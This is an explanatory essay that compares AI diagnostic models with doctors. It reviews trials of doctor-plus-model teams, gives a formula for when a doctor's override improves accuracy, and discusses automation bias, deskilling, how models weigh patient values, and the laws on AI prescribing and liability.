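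The other system, MIRA, works inside a simulated hospital record, where it can question a patient, order tests, prescribe drugs and recommend admission. On 311 old emergency cases, it made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians. It also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with the physicians' 38.3%. Xing points out that MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors, which could explain some of its lead. Most of that lead came from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis. Both MIRA and the doctors did worst on pneumonia and urinary infections, where the gap between them was smallest. These infections are much more common reasons for going to an emergency department. The ten physicians came from internal medicine, radiology and blood cancer care, so none was an emergency specialist.

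All of these results come from simulations or old records, which tends to favour the AI. But the studies also used old models (Gemini 1.5 Flash for the new version of AMIE, GPT-4o and o1-preview for MIRA), so current models would probably score higher on the same tests.

### A doctor with a model against the model alone

A doctor who uses a model could do better than the model alone by accepting its good ideas and rejecting its bad ones, but this didn't happen in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

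Part of the problem was that the doctors had little practice with chatbots, while the researchers had written careful prompts for GPT-4's solo attempt. Later trials tested whether doctors could do better on other tasks or with better tools. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors five cases in which they had to decide how to manage the patient's care instead of making a diagnosis. McDuff and colleagues (2025) had 20 doctors list up to ten possible diagnoses for 302 difficult NEJM cases, with help from a model that Google had adapted for medicine. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians and a model assess each case independently. The software then showed where the two agreed and disagreed, and the clinician made the final decision.

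| Trial | Doctor alone | Doctor with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025), diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues (2025), diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |

In every trial, doctors scored higher with the model than without it, but they never outscored the model. They came close in the second trial, and the difference in the last one wasn't statistically significant. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could also be due to chance. Patients seem to prefer a doctor who forms an opinion before consulting the model, and these trials provide no good evidence that this would make diagnoses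 much less accurate.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. If this holds for doctors, the trials should become less favourable to them as models improve.

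These trials all used written cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 real visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model, and others didn't. AI Consult read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, interrupting only when something looked wrong. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the tool.

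The Penda study is better evidence about ordinary care than any score on NEJM puzzles, but it didn't detect a significant difference in how many patients felt better afterwards, and OpenAI helped to run it. Most of Penda's clinicians have less training than doctors, so they may have benefited more from the model than doctors would. No patient received care from the model alone, so the study shows that AI helps clinicians but not whether a clinician improves on the care AI would give by itself.

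Specialised fields may leave more room for doctors to work with AI. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes a study of complex heart cases in which general cardiologists who used AMIE improved their management in 64% of cases and made it worse in 3%. AMIE listed a wide range of possible diagnoses, and the cardiologists used their general knowledge to confirm which ones fitted. This suggests a sensible division of work, although the comparison was again with cardiologists who had no AI.

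### When a doctor's check helps

Some arithmetic shows why the doctor's contribution gets harder to make. Suppose that a model proposes a diagnosis and a doctor either accepts it or replaces it. Let *m* be the share of cases the model gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that the doctor overturns. The pair ends up right in the cases where the model was right and the doctor left it alone, plus those where the model was wrong and the doctor fixed it:

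m(1 − o) + (1 − m)c

The model alone is right in *m* of cases. Subtracting that leaves (1 − m)c − m·o, so the doctor helps only if

(1 − m)c > m·o, or equivalently c > m·o / (1 − m)

MAI-DxO scored *m* = 0.83 on the hard cases. If a doctor overturned 5% of its right answers, *c*, the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects, would have to exceed 0.83 × 0.05 / 0.17, or about 0.24, for the doctor to improve on the model's accuracy. Out of 1,000 patients, the model would get 830 right and 170 wrong. The doctor would overturn about 42 of the right answers, and so would have to correct more than 42 of the wrong ones. The 5% is invented for illustration, and Microsoft didn't test doctors who used MAI-DxO.

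The hurdle rises steeply as the model improves:

| Model's accuracy | Share of its errors the doctor must correct, if the doctor overturns 5% of its right answers | The same, if the doctor overturns 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 83% | 24% | 5% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 97% | Impossible | 32% |

Once a model is right more than about 95% of the time, a doctor who wrongly overrules it in one case out of 20 introduces more errors than they correct, even if they catch all of the model's mistakes. A doctor who almost never overrules it wrongly can still help, so the most useful doctor beside a very good model might be one who intervenes rarely and for a specific reason.

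To correct a model's error, a doctor has to doubt its answer and then find the right one. Suppose a doctor doubts half of the model's wrong answers, and then finds the right diagnosis 36% of the time, the rate at which physicians solved Microsoft's hard cases. That makes *c* 0.18, which falls short of 0.24. Cases the model gets wrong are probably harder than average for the doctor too. But a doctor who has examined the patient may have information the model was never given, which could raise *c* a great deal.

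The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many of the model's right answers the doctors lost in the trial by McDuff and colleagues. The model's list included the right diagnosis in 59.1% of cases and the assisted doctors' lists in 51.7%. The doctors must therefore have missed the diagnosis in at least about one in eight of the cases the model got right, and in more if they corrected any of its errors. The estimate is rough because the doctors questioned the model themselves, and some may never have seen its best list.

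Counting right answers treats every mistake as equally bad, which undervalues doctors if they mostly catch the dangerous ones. If each error a doctor corrects would have done five times as much harm as each error the doctor introduces, the required *c* in the first example falls from 0.24 to about 0.05. Models may well make dangerous errors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a 2025 test of 31 models, called NOHARM, in which the worst model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Scores on general medical tests predicted a model's safety only moderately well. Newer models are probably safer, but a clinic couldn't confirm that from diagnostic scores alone.

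### Trusting the model too much or too little

Automation bias lowers *c*, because doctors who give in to it leave the model's errors in place. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

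With these values and m = 28/40 = 0.7, the formula gives the most experienced radiologists an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.823 + 0.3 × 0.455 = 71%, barely better than the computer's suggestions alone. The least experienced would be right in only 62% of cases, so patients would do better if those radiologists copied the computer. However, the most experienced group had only five radiologists, and grading a scan leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than most diagnoses do.

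Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to stop its errors from misleading them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who got sound advice throughout scored 84.9%, while those who got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Explanations may not help much either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues found that a deliberately biased model cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model didn't significantly reduce the drop.

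Doctors can also trust AI too little. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to estimate the chance that patients in written cases had a urinary tract infection. The doctors then saw a result and could revise their estimates. Some learned that the result came from an AI prediction, and others that it came from a dipstick, a common urine test strip. Both were equally accurate, but doctors revised their estimates by 41% less for the AI. If a dipstick result would have moved a doctor from 50% sure to 80% sure, the AI would have moved them only to about 68%.

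About a third of the Danish doctors largely ignored the AI. Those who used it made two other mistakes. They treated positive and negative results as equally informative when they weren't, and when they also saw a second signal that added nothing new, they counted the same information twice. If a doctor thinks an infection is as likely as not, and a result multiplies the odds by four, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Counting the result twice makes them 16 to 1, or 94%, and a doctor who was undecided about antibiotics now prescribes them. Antibiotic prescribing did rise with the AI signal. So an accurate tool can still lead to worse treatment if doctors don't know how to read it.

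A third influence is whether doctors keep the skill to disagree with the model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres started using it to spot polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the drop happened within months.

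The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed, such as the workload or the kind of patient who had a colonoscopy without AI. If the effect is real, it weakens the argument for keeping the doctor as a safety net, though it doesn't harm patients while the AI is running and correct. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted bad suggestions better than beginners did, and they had presumably gained that experience largely by reading scans without help. Doctors who train with AI from the first day may have a lower *c* just as *m* rises.

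Doctors might still contribute more at the start of a case, before the important facts are known. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes an April 2026 study of 21 models, all of which reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing possible diagnoses along the way. But in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2026), another study led by Brodeur, OpenAI's o1 gave second opinions on 76 real emergency patients. At triage, when the least was known, it gave the exact diagnosis or something very close 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for doctors.

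### Examining, operating and noticing

These scores all come from cases that somebody had already written up as text. Much of a doctor's work happens before or after the write-up, though not all of it necessarily needs a doctor.

**Physical examination** still needs a human for now, though often not a doctor. AMIE's plans separate what a patient can do during an online visit, such as taking their own temperature, from what generally requires physical contact, such as blood tests and scans. Nurses and technicians already do most of the hands-on work. Feeling an abdomen for a lump takes more training, but nurse practitioners have it. One of AMIE's sample plans, for a fictional man with headaches and high blood pressure, shows why somebody should be in the room. The plan sensibly included tests for a rare adrenal tumour, but AMIE's creators admit that it could have explicitly considered whether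 his blood pressure was already dangerously high, which a nurse with a cuff could have checked in a minute.

**Procedures** vary more in whether they need a doctor. A major operation needs a surgeon, and no result in this section is relevant to that. But taking blood doesn't need a doctor, and Britain trains nurses to do colonoscopies. Surgeons and others who do procedures could become busier if models find more disease that needs treating. That would protect some doctors' jobs for reasons that have little to do with comfort, but it wouldn't help doctors who mostly talk and prescribe.

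Chida thinks AI can't **notice what a patient hasn't said**, and the tests above mostly don't measure this skill. Microsoft's gatekeeper answers the diagnostician's questions but gives no nonverbal cues, such as looking at the floor when cancer comes up. A text-only model would have missed the worry of the woman in Chida's story unless she typed something about her sister. But noticing such hints takes an attentive person, and a nurse or a relative may do it as well as a doctor. Recordings of real consultations suggest that many doctors don't respond to most of them. Models that can see and hear may eventually notice them without human help, though in Google's video test they hadn't caught up with doctors.

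### Weighing a treatment against what the patient wants

In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), the physician Andrew Parsons argues that management takes a different kind of thinking from diagnosis. An experienced doctor diagnoses largely by matching the patient to a remembered pattern, and unsurprisingly a model trained on medical writing can do this too. Management decisions, such as which test to run, what to try and what to monitor, have no single right answer, so there is less of a pattern to match. According to the headline, doctors are still better at management.

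The scores don't support that conclusion very well. In the study of o1, the model scored 89% for management and doctors scored 34%. AMIE's plans also did better than doctors' plans. But graders can only mark a plan against a guideline or an expert's opinion of what is reasonable. Suppose two patients have the same cancer, and one would accept months of sickness for a small chance of living longer, while the other wants to feel well enough to travel. They need different plans, and you can't tell from the guideline which plan is right for each.

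Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether models adjust their advice to a patient's wishes. Basu gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a cancer case and a heart case, and added a sentence about what the patient cared about, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each model rated from 1 to 5 how aggressive its recommended treatment was.

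All four models acknowledged the patient's wishes every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, or 13% to 27% of the maximum. (The paper also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its own index.) Where Basu had predicted a direction, the ratings moved that way in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. With no wishes stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude and Gemini averaged 2.0. That 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of the patient's wishes, so treatment could depend more on which model the clinic had bought than on what the patient wanted.

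The study is very small, with two cases and one attempt at each combination, and the models graded their own advice. A small change in advice may also be correct, since a man with chest pain who dislikes hospitals may still need to go to one. Most importantly, Basu tested no doctors. Doctors have habits too, and a patient who sees a surgeon is more likely to hear about surgery. Giving doctors the same cases and sentences would be useful.

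Choosing a treatment plan mainly requires the patient, along with somebody who will ask what they want and check that the plan reflects it. A specialist nurse can often do that. A model could too, if it gave the patient's answer enough weight instead of just repeating it. The argument for a doctor is strongest when the choice depends on knowing how a treatment goes in practice, such as how similar patients tend to feel six months after the operation.

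### Who signs, and who can prescribe

Unlike everything above, legal responsibility and control of prescriptions depend more on the law than on ability. A model could be better than every doctor at choosing a drug and still not be allowed to prescribe it. AMIE outperformed primary care doctors on the harder questions in a drug-knowledge test that its developers made from American and British reference books, but this did not change who could sign a prescription.

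The law already doesn't always require a doctor. Nurse practitioners prescribe throughout the United States. Since 2018 the FDA has also allowed a system then called IDx-DR to check photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes without a doctor interpreting them. The software indicates whether the patient should see an eye specialist, but clinic staff with a few hours' training still have to take the photographs, and someone still has to treat any damage.

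AI has begun prescribing on a small scale. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI can renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones such as opioids. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI acted alone. Renewals are a cautious place to start because a human has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. Many doctors would also gladly give up this work. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would go further and let AI count as a prescriber where the state and the FDA both agree.

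Illinois, by contrast, banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as paperwork. An Illinois resident who finds a chatbot more comforting than a therapist can't legally get therapy from the chatbot, so low use of AI therapists in the state would be weak evidence of what people prefer.

Responsibility is harder to hand over than prescribing, though a company can take on part of it. The firm behind IDx-DR accepts liability for its system's diagnoses, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its AI. An injured patient may find it as easy to get compensation from an insured company as from a doctor. But the argument from responsibility is also that patients should have a person who made the decision and can explain it to them, and they may not get one. A doctor who signs off hundreds of AI decisions a day can't really fill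 that role either. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", because the human takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. If the law keeps doctors mainly to sign off decisions, it protects their jobs without giving patients much of what they hoped a doctor would add.
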